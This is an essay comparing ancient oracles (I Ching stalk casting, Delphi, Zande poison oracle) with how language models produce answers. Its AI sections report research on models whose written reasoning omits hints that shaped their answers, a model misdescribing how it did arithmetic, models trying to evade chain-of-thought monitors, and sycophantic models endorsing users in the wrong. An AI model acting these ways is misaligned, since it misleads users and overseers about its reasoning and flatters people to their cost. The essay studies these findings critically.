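5. Set aside the single stalk and both remainders, then gather up the rest.

Two more rounds with the remaining stalks complete one line. The number of stalks left after those rounds, divided by four, is the line's score. A full hexagram takes eighteen rounds.

The odds follow from the remainders. In the first round, 48 stalks are left to count after the single stalk comes out. Because 48 is divisible by four, a left-hand remainder of 1, 2 or 3 goes with a right-hand remainder of 3, 2 or 1 respectively, and a remainder of 4 goes with another 4. With the single stalk added, the round removes 5 stalks in the first three cases and 9 in the fourth. If the division is random enough to make the four cases equally likely, the chance of removing 5 is 3/4 and the chance of removing 9 is 1/4.

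The next two rounds work differently because they begin with a number of stalks divisible by four. Taking out the single stalk leaves three more than a multiple of four. If the left-hand remainder is 1 or 2, the right-hand remainder is 2 or 1 respectively, and the round removes 4 stalks, including the single one. If the left-hand remainder is 3 or 4, the right-hand remainder is 4 or 3, and the round removes 8. Each result has a chance of 1/2.

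| Score | Stalks left | Stalks removed in the three rounds | Chance with stalks | Chance with three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 9, then 8 and 8 | 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 | 1/8 |
| 7 | 28 | 5, then 8 and 8; or 9, then one 4 and one 8 | 3/16 + 2/16 = 5/16 | 3/8 |
| 8 | 32 | 5, then one 4 and one 8; or 9, then 4 and 4 | 6/16 + 1/16 = 7/16 | 3/8 |
| 9 | 36 | 5, then 4 and 4 | 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 | 1/8 |

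In the I Ching's coin method, a person tosses three coins and adds up their values, counting heads as 3 and tails as 2. Three tails make 6 and three heads make 9, each with a one in eight chance, and mixed throws give 7 or 8.

With either coins or stalks, a line is as likely to be solid as broken, so each of the 64 hexagrams is equally likely to come up first. Each line also has a one in four chance of changing. With coins, solid and broken lines are equally likely to change, but with stalks a solid line is three times as likely to change as a broken one.

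This affects the second hexagram a good deal. After any changes, a line cast with stalks has a ten in sixteen chance of being broken. The hexagram of six broken lines is therefore the final result about once in 17 casts, and the one with six solid lines about once in 360. With coins, each would appear once in 64. Someone who switches from stalks to coins to save time changes the odds, though few people would notice without keeping records for years.

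Suppose a woman asks about starting a business. She divides the 49 stalks into 22 and 27. She takes one from the right, which leaves 26, and both bundles have a remainder of 2. She has removed five stalks and has 44 left. She divides these into 21 and 23, takes one from the right, and gets remainders of 1 and 2, so four more come out. The last division, into 18 and 22, gives remainders of 2 and 1, and another four come out. That leaves 36 stalks, and the bottom line scores 9. The other lines might go like this:

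| Line | Removed in each round | Stalks left | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (top) | 5, 4, 8 | 32 | 8 | Broken |
| 5 | 5, 8, 8 | 28 | 7 | Solid |
| 4 | 5, 8, 4 | 32 | 8 | Broken |
| 3 | 9, 4, 4 | 32 | 8 | Broken |
| 2 | 5, 4, 8 | 32 | 8 | Broken |
| 1 (bottom) | 5, 4, 4 | 36 | 9 | Solid, changing |

This is hexagram 3, Zhun, which Shaughnessy translates as "Sprouting". Its general text advises against going anywhere and says it is beneficial to establish a lord. He translates the text for the changing line as "Spiraling around. Beneficial to affirm about residing. Beneficial to establish a lord." When the bottom line changes from solid to broken, Zhun becomes Bi, "Allying", whose text begins with "Auspicious" but ends with a warning for a "latter man".

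None of these texts mentions a business. She has to decide whether the lord stands for a manager, a partner or herself, and whether "residing" means she should keep her present job.

She was fairly lucky to have only one changing line to read. The chance that no line changes is (3/4)⁶, or about 18 percent, and exactly one changes in about 36 percent of casts. In the remaining 47 percent or so, two or more lines change, and their texts may conflict. A seventh-century commentary written under Kong Yingda advised diviners who did not know which line to follow to go back to the hexagram's general text. So chance does not fully determine the answer, even before anyone interprets the words.

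### A reconstructed method

The stalk method is a later reconstruction, though handbooks often present it as the original one. The instructions come from a passage in an early commentary on the I Ching. That passage is missing from an otherwise almost complete copy of the commentary found at Mawangdui in southern China, in a tomb closed in 168 BC. The scholar Zhang Zhenglang concluded that somebody wrote the passage later, perhaps around 100 BC, when the I Ching was already many centuries old. The passage is too brief to follow without help. The full procedure comes from the twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi, who admitted that he had imagined much of what he said about ancient practice.

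Excavated records are another reason for doubt. Diviners of the Warring States period (about 475 to 221 BC) wrote down their results as numbers, and Shaughnessy reproduces a count of 984 of these numbers. Sixes make up 49 percent and eights less than 3 percent, whereas the traditional method should produce about 6 percent sixes and 44 percent eights. These records do not quote the I Ching, so the diviners may have been using other systems, but they were certainly not sorting 49 stalks in Zhu Xi's way. Jia Lianxiang has suggested that they divided the stalks into three bundles. That method would produce many sixes and nearly the right share of sevens, but far too many eights.

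Shaughnessy doubts that early users of the I Ching had changing lines at all. Old Chinese stories of divination report results in a form such as "Zhun *zhi* Bi". The word *zhi* usually works like the English possessive, so "Zhun's Bi" would name the one line of Zhun that differs from Bi. Later readers took *zhi* to mean "goes to", as if one hexagram had turned into the other. Speakers in the same stories also use this form when they quote the book in an argument and nobody has cast anything, which is strong evidence for Shaughnessy's reading.

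Shaughnessy proposes that early diviners worked in two steps, first finding a hexagram and then making a further divination to choose one of its six lines. In a review of his book, Olech (2025) notes that Shaughnessy had already suggested this in his doctoral dissertation and now has more excavated material to support it. Records from the Warring States period show diviners following up one result with another.

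The evidence for two steps is weaker than the evidence about *zhi*. Shaughnessy relies heavily on a story about the state of Wei, in which one divination produced Zhun as a whole and the next produced its first line. If the two casts were independent, the second would produce the same hexagram as the first only once in 64 times, so he suspects that they were two stages of one procedure. But the diviner asks about a different brother each time, and whoever wrote the story down may have arranged the coincidence. Shaughnessy calls the proposal speculative.

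If he is right, an early consultation always ended with one of 384 short texts. The later method has 4,096 possible outcomes, many of which combine several texts.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers first train it on a huge collection of text. The model receives a passage and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that control the calculation, to make that token slightly more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights contain a great deal of information about grammar, facts, arguments and how people usually reply to one another.

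A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, on people's judgments of which of two replies is better, and on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. This training shapes the model's manner and the advice it tends to give. Users can't see the examples or the judgments.

When somebody asks a question, the model receives it along with the earlier conversation, any documents or search results, and usually instructions from the company that are hidden from the user. The model calculates a probability for each possible first token of the reply. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one, until the reply is complete.

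The draw is one reason the same question can get different answers. Suppose a man asks whether he should take a job in another city, and the model gives "It" a 60 percent chance of being the first word of the reply, "Yes" 30 percent and "No" 10 percent. Two attempts would start with the same word 46 percent of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Every later token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that starts with "Yes" will probably give reasons for moving. Developers can make the draw less random by lowering a setting called the temperature. At half the standard value, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to total 100 percent, so the figures become about 78, 20 and 2 percent.

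A model can still give different answers to the same request when the random draw is removed. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, and had it choose the most probable token every time. They got 80 different replies, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. The computers had processed the requests in groups of different sizes, which slightly changed how they rounded the numbers. When two tokens were almost equally probable, this could change which one the model chose. After the researchers stopped group size from affecting the calculation, all 1,000 replies were the same.

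Answers also vary because the user words the question differently, the product remembers an earlier conversation, or the company replaces the model. Someone who gets two conflicting answers can't tell from the text alone which of these caused the difference.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and products often show users all or part of it, or a summary. This appears to be a record of how the model reached its answer, which no ancient oracle offered. The record is useful, but it can leave out factors that changed the answer.

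In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading Anthropic model, mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

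Both have since been replaced by newer models, whose rates may be better or worse. The experiment also used questions that a model could often answer without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) looked at harder tasks, where the model needs written steps to reach the answer. The model had much more difficulty hiding what it was doing on these tasks, though it was still possible with enough help.

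Written reasoning deserves more trust when the answer depends on working through it, as in a long calculation. If a model writes three paragraphs before advising a man to take a job, they may justify an answer that his wording had already made likely. It is worth checking whether the arguments are good, but he can't assume they explain why he got that answer.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study the calculation directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total, while another worked out that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrongly said it had used the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The researchers said their tracing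 method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A neuron in a network is a small unit that takes in many numbers and produces one. Recent work challenges the standard view in this field that single neurons are hard to understand because each one mixes unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative outputs count separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

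If these findings hold for the largest models, researchers may be able to identify what individual neurons do more easily than they expected. But a reply depends on how huge numbers of neurons work together over hundreds of tokens, so a person can know what each one does and still not know why the model recommended one treatment over another. Most users can't examine the neurons anyway, because the companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish the weights.

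### Information about the question

The closest published comparison of oracles with machine learning is *Reducing the contingency of the world* (Larsson and Viktorelius, 2022). It studies a project that used past voyages and weather records to predict how a cargo ship would behave, so that the crew could save fuel and still arrive on time. Language models are also built by machine learning, which means fitting a system to data, but the ship system was much simpler and produced estimates instead of prose.

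Larsson and Viktorelius found several similarities to divination. Like a diviner, the data specialists translated a practical problem into a language the crew did not share, then translated the result back. The system's estimates often contradicted the crew's experience. When a prediction failed, those involved could blame the model's design or say somebody had used the tool incorrectly, so one failure did not discredit the method. The developers also thought the system would be most useful in rough or changeable weather. Larsson and Viktorelius compare this with the Trobriand islanders of the Pacific, who used magic for dangerous voyages in deep water.

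The part about specialists fits language models less well. A chatbot answers in ordinary words, so users don't need a data scientist to read the answer and may not realise that it needs interpretation.

Larsson and Viktorelius also describe magic as doing one thing to achieve another, like sticking needles in a doll to hurt a person, and say that machine learning does something similar when it handles numbers instead of steering a ship. An important difference is that the numbers came from real ships in real weather, whereas the doll has no such connection with the victim. Larsson and Viktorelius do recognise that people can test machine learning systematically, unlike magic, and that it is better equipped to reduce uncertainty.

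The I Ching shows the difference most clearly. Archonidas asked the oracle at Dodona whether to sail to Sicily. If he had cast yarrow stalks instead, each of the 64 hexagrams would have been equally likely to come up first, whatever the season or the condition of his ship, because the stalks carry no information about the voyage. A good reader may use the book's general advice to say something wise, but any fit between the text and the question comes from the reader. Some Chinese diviners even made the meaning depend on the character of the person asking.

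If he had asked a language model, changing "June" to "January" in his question would have changed the calculation from the first token of the reply. The model was trained on a great deal of text about winter storms, ancient ships and the route to Sicily, so it would have been more likely to advise him to wait. It could have been wrong about all of this, but its answer would have depended on the facts he gave it and on what people have written about them.

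The model's answer also depends on things that should not matter. If Archonidas wrote that he had dreamed of Sicily for years, the model might encourage him to go, because it was trained partly on people's preferences, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. With the I Ching, his hopes don't affect how the stalks fall.

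## Interpreting an unclear answer

### Croesus and the great empire

In the 540s BC, Croesus, the king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, asked the oracle at Delphi whether he should make war on the Persians. He trusted the oracle because it had passed a test he had set. It replied that if he attacked, he would destroy a great empire. Croesus was overjoyed and attacked, but he lost the war and destroyed his own empire.

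Rodkey (2015), in *Herodotean oracles*, looks at whom Herodotus blames for such mistakes. After the defeat, Delphi told Croesus that he should have sent again for a clearer answer, and he accepted the blame. He had also misread another answer, which promised that his rule was safe "until a mule became king of the Medes", as meaning that it was safe for ever. But Cyrus, who defeated him, had a Persian father and a Median mother, and so was of mixed parentage, like a mule. Fontenrose thought this unfair on Croesus, since by the same logic anybody with parents from different peoples is a mule.

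Croesus learned very little from the answer about the empire. Suppose he had thought that a war gave him a 40 percent chance of destroying Persia, a 40 percent chance of losing his own kingdom and a 20 percent chance of a draw. A truthful prediction that a great empire would fall rules out the draw and leaves the other two at 50 percent each. He should have worried more about the stakes but still considered himself as likely to lose as to win.

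### The wooden wall

Athens sent envoys to Delphi shortly before the Persian king Xerxes invaded Greece in 480 BC. The first answer was clear. In G. C. Macaulay's translation, *The History of Herodotus* (1890), the Pythia called them wretched, asked why they were still sitting there, and told them to flee to the ends of the earth. The envoys despaired. Timon, a leading citizen of Delphi, advised them to go back with suppliants' branches. According to Herodotus, they asked the god for "some better oracle about our native land" and said they would not leave the sanctuary without one.

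The second answer was much harder to understand. In Herodotus's text, the oracle predicted that the enemy would take everything in Attica, the territory of Athens, but that Zeus would grant the city's goddess "a wood-built wall" as a stronghold for the Athenians and their children. It told the Athenians not to wait for the army coming from Asia. In the last two lines, the oracle addressed the island of Salamis, just off the coast, as "divine" and predicted that it would bring death to the sons of women at seed time or harvest.

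The envoys reported this to the people. Some of the older men thought the wall was the Acropolis, the citadel of Athens, because a thorn hedge had once surrounded it. Others thought the wall was the fleet, but they could not explain the lines about Salamis. The professional interpreters said those lines foretold an Athenian defeat there and advised the whole population to leave Attica and settle elsewhere.

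Themistocles, a newly prominent politician, argued that the interpreters had misread the ending. He said the god would have called Salamis cruel if Athenians were going to die there. Because the god had called the island divine, the dead would be Persians, and the city should prepare to fight at sea. Herodotus reports that the Athenians preferred his interpretation to the experts' advice. The Greeks won the battle of Salamis. A few people had barricaded the Acropolis with timber, believing this was the wall, and the Persians killed them.

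Themistocles had a weak argument about the wording. Poets often called places divine, and because the lines do not say whose sons would die, they would have fitted a defeat just as well. He had better reasons to fight at sea, since Athens had a large new fleet, built on his earlier advice with revenue from its silver mines. Arguing about the wall let the assembly compare holding the citadel, emigrating and fighting at sea, and it chose a plan the city had the means to carry out.

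Rodkey argues that Herodotus blames people less for guessing wrong than for how they interpret the oracle. Someone who received an oracle had to consider whether the message was genuine, whether the god wished him well, what the words meant and what to do about them. Kings tended to rely on their own cleverness and on advisers who wanted to please them. At Xerxes' court, Onomacritus recited the oracles that foretold success and left out any that foretold failure. When the Persian general Mardonius asked about ominous oracles, the men who knew of some kept quiet for fear of displeasing him. In Athens, anyone who proposed a reading had to defend it against people who disagreed.

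That is a real advantage, but Herodotus wrote when everybody knew who had won. If the Athenians had lost at Salamis, the same debate could have been told as a story about a city that wrongly ignored its experts.

### Why the answers were unclear

Modern scholars disagree about why so many famous oracles are ambiguous. One explanation is that the oracle was hedging, and *Oracular Ambiguity as a Mediation Triple* (Kindt 2008) traces this view through earlier scholarship. Roland Crahay called the practice *obscurité diplomatique*, the deliberate use of obscure language that would fit whatever happened. H. W. Parke and D. E. W. Wormell argued in 1956 that vague or pictorial language protected the Pythia because people could find a suitable meaning afterwards. They had in mind cases like Sparta's attack on the city of Tegea. The Pythia had promised the Spartans Tegea's plain to dance on and to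 measure out with a line. The Spartans brought shackles for their prisoners, but they lost and had to measure the plain as slaves in those same shackles.

Some ancient writers thought the same. In a satire by Lucian, the minor god Momus complains that Apollo's oracles are so cryptic that listeners "need another Apollo to interpret them".

If the oracle was hedging, ambiguity is a reason to think that an answer really came from Delphi, but Fontenrose treated it mainly as a sign that somebody had made the answer up. He found the same tricks in folktales, where a man avoids a snake but is killed by someone with a snake on his shield, or hears a condition that sounds impossible and then sees it come true.

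Kindt rejects the hedging explanation because most of the riddles fit very few outcomes. Cleomenes of Sparta, for example, heard from Delphi that he would take Argos. He set fire to a grove where enemy soldiers were hiding, and only then learned that it belonged to a hero called Argos, so the prophecy had been fulfilled by the grove and not the city. Parmeniscus had lost the ability to laugh, and the Pythia told him that "the Mother" would restore it at home. He went home and nothing happened. But when he later visited the statue of Leto, Apollo's mother, on the island of Delos, he found an ugly lump of wood and burst out laughing. A priest trying to cover every outcome is unlikely to have planned for either event.

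Kindt thinks the Greeks used these stories to reflect on the limits of human knowledge. The gods could see past, present and future together, while people had to interpret a message using what they already knew. Cleomenes, for example, knew of only one Argos. On this view, the obscurity reminded listeners that they were not gods, and those who saw only what they wanted to see got the answer wrong.

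Kindt's objection to the hedging explanation is convincing for most of the stories, and Rodkey independently calls the answer about the great empire unrepresentative. But her objection also supports Fontenrose, because an answer that fits only one bizarre event was most likely written by somebody who already knew about the event. Kindt's own view explains why Greeks enjoyed these stories and kept telling them, and it can be true even if they invented every one.

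The dispute matters less for ordinary consultants, since most of the answers attested in early sources are plain. A plain answer could also protect the oracle from being proved wrong. If Zeus told Archonidas that it was better not to sail to Sicily and he then did badly at home, nobody could show that he would have done better in Sicily.

### Mu Jiang and Nan Kuai

The *Zuozhuan* is a Chinese history of the years 722 to 468 BC, probably written in the fourth century BC. In some of its stories, the meaning of an answer depends on the character of the person who asked. Shaughnessy translates two of the clearest examples.

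Mu Jiang was the widow of one duke of Lu, a state in eastern China, and the mother of the next. In 575 BC, at her lover's urging, she pressed her son to depose the heads of the two leading families and threatened to depose him if he refused. She spent the rest of her life as a prisoner in the Eastern Palace. When she first went there, a scribe divined about her future and announced the hexagram Sui, "Following". He said this meant she would soon get out.

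Mu Jiang disagreed. She quoted the book's text for the hexagram, "Prime, Receipt, Benefit, Affirmed. Without trouble", and explained the four main words as virtues. A person who had them could follow and come to no harm, but she said she had none of them, because she had taken part in disorder, damaged the state, hurt herself and behaved licentiously. She said, "I will surely die here," and she died there in 564 BC.

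The scribe had apparently bent the result to flatter her, and she corrected him by being honest about herself. He had obtained "the 'eight' of Gen" and converted it into Following, although five of the six lines differ between the two hexagrams. In nearly all the other *Zuozhuan* stories that pair two hexagrams, only one line differs. Shaughnessy calls the scribe's conversion "professional chicanery".

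Nan Kuai, also from Lu, served its most powerful family. By 530 BC he felt the family had treated him unfairly, and he was thinking of rebelling. He divined and got the line "Yellow skirts. Prime auspiciousness", which delighted him. He showed it to a nobleman, Zifu Huibo, and asked how it would go if he undertook something, without saying what.

Huibo replied that the line was good for loyal and sincere undertakings and that any other kind would certainly fail. In his reading, yellow, the colour of the centre, stood for loyalty; a skirt, which adorned the lower body, stood for support; and "prime" stood for excellence. A man who lacked any of the three could not rely on the line, however lucky it sounded. Huibo added that nobody could use the book to divine about dangerous schemes, and asked what this undertaking was. Nan Kuai rebelled anyway and offered his home base to a neighbouring state.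 Two years later the people of his base turned against him, and he fled into exile.

Under Huibo's rule, a rebel could not treat a lucky line as permission. But believers could also use the rule to protect the book, by blaming any failure on the consultant's lack of virtue. The rule worked only if the consultant judged himself honestly or had a friend who would do it for him. Later writers who knew how both lives ended may also have shaped the stories. Mu Jiang's explanation of the four words also appears, almost word for word, in an early commentary on the I Ching, so scholars have to ask which text came first.

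Other consultants used the same freedom of interpretation to get what they wanted. In 548 BC, Cui Zhu, the most powerful man in the state of Qi, wanted to marry a beautiful widow. The line he got by divination describes a man who enters his palace and does not see his wife, and it ends with the word "Ominous". His scribes all called it auspicious. When an adviser pointed out what the text meant, Cui Zhu said it must refer to her former husband, and he married her. After his sons feuded over who would be his heir, he and his wife both killed themselves.

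In the story of the two brothers of Wei, a dead ancestor had already appeared in dreams to two officials and told one of them to make the younger brother, Yuan, the next ruler. The text for the hexagram contained the word *yuan*, "prime". One official wondered whether it meant the elder brother. The other replied that the ancestor had named Yuan, so Yuan counted as the elder. They also had good practical reasons to choose Yuan, since the elder brother could not walk well and by custom could not perform the ancestral rites. The divination seems mainly to have confirmed a decision they were already inclined to make.

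### Whether an unclear answer makes people think

Kindt argues that an ambiguous answer gave people a chance to reconsider the assumptions behind their interpretation. The Athenians took that chance, but Croesus didn't. Cheng and colleagues similarly claim that the benefit of oracles in general came from forming the question and noticing one's reaction to the answer.

Cheng and colleagues take their main evidence about reactions from experiments by the psychologists Mariela Jaffé and Rainer Greifeneder. In these experiments, people's feelings about how a coin landed reflected preferences they had stated beforehand. Suppose a woman tosses a coin to choose between two jobs and is disappointed when it comes up heads. She has learned that she wants the other job, and she can take it whatever the coin shows. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such aids are most useful when people treat the result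 as a prompt and don't simply obey it.

A coin toss gives a clear result, so the coin experiments do not show that vague answers are better than clear ones. The coin helps because the person tossing it cannot influence the result by hoping and is free to ignore it. A preference is also not necessarily a good guide. Croesus's delight at his answer showed what he wanted, and he would have been better off distrusting that delight.

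### Models that answer clearly and agree

Cheng and colleagues point out that language models tend to give specific, confident answers and rarely ask what the user means. When a question leaves something out, a model tends to fill the gap with its own assumption. If a man asks whether he should take a job in another city and doesn't mention his wife's career, the model may advise him as if she could easily move.

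When Cheng and colleagues retrained small models to give fewer verdicts, the models asked more clarifying questions, but an automatic rating system scored their replies lower. Confident advice can also make users too sure of themselves. In a 2026 study by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, which Cheng and colleagues cite, people who received AI advice became less willing to admit that they didn't know an answer. This happened even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

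Models are also often sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, selecting only posts where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models described the writer as not at fault in 51 percent of these cases. When given statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as deception or irresponsibility, the models endorsed the conduct 47 percent of the time. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the rates may have changed.

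The same researchers ran two experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 people read a dispute of this kind and then a reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the community's verdict. They then answered questions as if they were the writer. In the second, 800 people talked with a model for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own past. The researchers had set up the model to be either sycophantic or not. The table gives the difference the sycophantic version made, on scales from 1 to 7.

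| Measure | Written dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, which may partly explain why fewer people wanted to make peace.

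The experiments measured people's intentions right after the reply, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The first experiment also compared a flattering reply with one that took the other side, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, which was probably good in these disputes.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a helpful comparison with a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. Their largest experiment was a three-week study of 1,364 participants, and Cheng and colleagues later searched its messages for oracle questions. One group used no chatbot. The other participants talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one every other day about matters such as relationships and careers.

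People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt better afterwards and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people who talked to the neutral or challenging chatbots. They were more certain of their views than people who talked to the challenging chatbot, but no more certain than those who talked to the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. These results suggest that the first experiment of 2025 overstates how much flattery alone raises people's confidence. They don't settle the matter, because the studies asked different questions, and feeling certain is not quite the same as believing one was in the right.

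The clearest effects in the three-week study were on participants' attitudes toward other people. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with others as before. They still preferred asking friends and family for advice to asking the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group. These differences are small, though people may use such systems for years.

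Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly to all three kinds of chatbot, without labels and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 percent. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, while those who chose the sycophantic one were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Xerxes probably enjoyed listening to Onomacritus for much the same reasons.

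### What a vague answer protects

A model could avoid flattering anyone by being as vague as the oracles in Herodotus, but then its users could not catch its mistakes. The Pythia told Croesus only that "a great empire" would fall, so when he was defeated, Delphi could blame him for misreading her. If she had named Persia, his defeat would have counted against her. Vague statements also appeal to people because they readily take a general remark as an insight into their own lives.

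Suppose a woman wants to keep her mother's house, her brother wants to sell it, and she asks an AI model what to do. Nobody can prove wrong the answer that a home is worth more than money, but it brings her no closer to a decision. If the answer is that renting out the house would earn 9,000 dollars a year after repairs and tax, she can ask a letting agent and find out that the true figure is 5,000. A specific answer about facts is better than a vague one, even when it is wrong, provided she checks it. She has no such way to check a confident answer about how to weigh her wishes against her brother's.

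She can ask the model what it has assumed about her finances and her brother's, and which of those assumptions would change its answer. She can also describe the dispute as between two siblings without saying which one she is, so that the model is less likely to favor her. Another test is to start two new conversations, claiming to be the sister in one and the brother in the other, and keep everything else the same. If each answer favors whichever sibling she claims to be, she should ignore both.

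She might still want a verdict just to see how she feels about it, as people do when they flip a coin. A sycophantic model works poorly for this because it will seldom give her the answer she dreads, while a coin will half the time.

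## Checking a source whose workings cannot be seen

People who consulted an oracle could test its answers without seeing how it reached them. Croesus compared the answers with a fact he already knew. People who had no such fact repeated the question, or took it to somebody else, and looked for agreement. Several of these checks require no knowledge of how the source works, so SAPIENS's *The Age of Digital Divination* is too pessimistic in holding that nonspecialists can't really check either a diviner or a predictive algorithm for themselves.

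### Croesus and the seven oracles

Before he asked about war with Persia, Croesus wanted to find out which oracles knew the truth. According to Herodotus, he sent messengers to seven oracles, those at Delphi, Abae, Dodona, Branchidae near Miletus, and Ammon in Libya, and those of the heroes Amphiaraus and Trophonius. On the hundredth day from their departure, the messengers were to ask what Croesus was doing, write down the replies and bring them back. After they had left, he thought of something nobody would guess. On the appointed day he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid.

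The Pythia replied in verse that she could smell a tortoise boiling with lamb's flesh, with bronze below and bronze above. Croesus accepted this at once. He also believed Amphiaraus had answered truly, but Herodotus could not find out what that oracle or any of the other five had said.

This experiment is hard to fault. The messengers could not leak the answer, because Croesus had not yet thought of it when they left, and no news could travel from his capital to Greece in a day. He also chose something almost impossible to guess. If he had asked a yes-or-no question and all seven oracles had guessed, the chance of at least one being right would have been 127 in 128, and he might have trusted an oracle that had only guessed correctly.

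The test probably never happened in this form. Herodotus wrote about a century later, and the people of Delphi had good reason to repeat the story. The timing is also unlikely. If Delphi gave full consultations on only nine days a year, the hundredth day had about a one in 40 chance of being one of them, unless the priests made an exception for a king.

Some Greeks thought the test was wrong in principle. In the *Cyropaedia*, Xenophon's largely invented life of Cyrus, the defeated Croesus blames himself for testing whether Apollo could tell the truth instead of asking for what he needed. He says that even decent men dislike people who distrust them.

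### Agesipolis asks a second god

In 388 BC, King Agesipolis of Sparta was preparing to invade Argos. The Argives habitually claimed a sacred truce when a Spartan army approached, whether or not one was due. Xenophon reports in the *Hellenica* that Agesipolis went to Olympia and asked Zeus whether he could refuse such a truce without offending the gods. Zeus indicated that he could. The king then went to Delphi and asked Apollo whether he agreed with his father, Zeus, about the truce. Apollo said he certainly did, and Agesipolis invaded.

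This story is much better attested than the one about Croesus. Xenophon was alive at the time, and Raphals's table lists the consultation among those Fontenrose classed as historical.

Olympia and Delphi were separate sanctuaries with separate staff, so agreement between them could have been good evidence of what the gods thought. But Agesipolis told Apollo that Zeus had already answered, so Apollo could say no only by contradicting his own father. Aristotle mentions the question in his *Rhetoric* as an example of relying on a judgment that the other party cannot decently oppose. If Delphi would have said yes whatever Olympia had answered, its reply gave the king no new information about the truce, though it may have helped persuade other people.

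Someone who copies one model's answer into another and asks "Do you agree?" makes the same mistake. Models often endorse what users put to them, so it is safer to ask the second model the original question without showing it the first answer.

### Second sheep and separated diviners

Assyrian diviners could repeat a reading by killing another sheep and asking Shamash the same question. They called this a *piqittu*, or check. A second reading could help when the first sheep's liver was hard to read or showed good and bad marks in similar numbers. It could also show whether a clear result would recur.

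Repeating a consultation is a fair check only if the consultant decides to repeat it before he sees the first answer. Suppose a king wants to go to war and consults sheep livers that carry no information, and each reading has an even chance of being favourable. If he reads up to three livers and stops at the first favourable one, he will get approval seven times in eight. A person who keeps regenerating a chatbot's reply until it supports their plan is doing the same thing.

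A damaged text written in the name of King Sennacherib (reigned 705 to 681 BC) describes a stronger precaution. His father, Sargon, had died in battle and his men had not recovered the body for burial, so Sennacherib wanted to know what sin had caused this. He says he split his diviners into groups, kept the groups from meeting or speaking, and got the same answer from each. Scholars suspect that someone at the court of his son Esarhaddon composed the text to support reconciliation with Babylon, so it is doubtful evidence that the consultation took place. But whoever wrote it expected readers to understand that diviners who could talk to one another might agree only because they had conferred.

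Separating the diviners stopped them from copying one another, but they could still make the same mistake independently. They had learned from the same lists of omens, served the same king, and probably had similar ideas about which answer he wanted.

### The Zande reversal

The Azande had a check that could expose a fault in the poison. Evans-Pritchard described it with a case of suspected adultery. In the first test, the operator tells the poison to kill the fowl if the man is guilty and to spare it if he is innocent. If the fowl dies, the operator gives poison to another bird and reverses the condition, telling the poison to spare this one if the first verdict was true. The verdict stands only if one bird dies and the other lives. The Azande did not always run both tests, but they required both for important matters.

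Suppose a batch of poison kills nine birds in ten, whatever the question. If the operator kept the condition the same in both tests, both birds would die 81 percent of the time, and an innocent man would face two guilty verdicts that seemed to confirm each other. With the condition reversed, two deaths contradict each other and give no verdict. The batch then gives a valid verdict in only 18 percent of cases, and the users can tell from a run of failed tests that something is wrong.

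Within that 18 percent, guilty and innocent verdicts are equally common. The chance that the first bird dies and the second lives is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, and the chance of the opposite order is also 9 percent. In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested the same method for getting fair results from a biased coin. You toss it twice, ignore the result if both tosses match, and otherwise use the first toss. The reversal removes the poison's bias from the valid verdicts, but they still contain no more information about adultery than a fair coin toss, so the valid verdicts from such a batch would be right only half the time.

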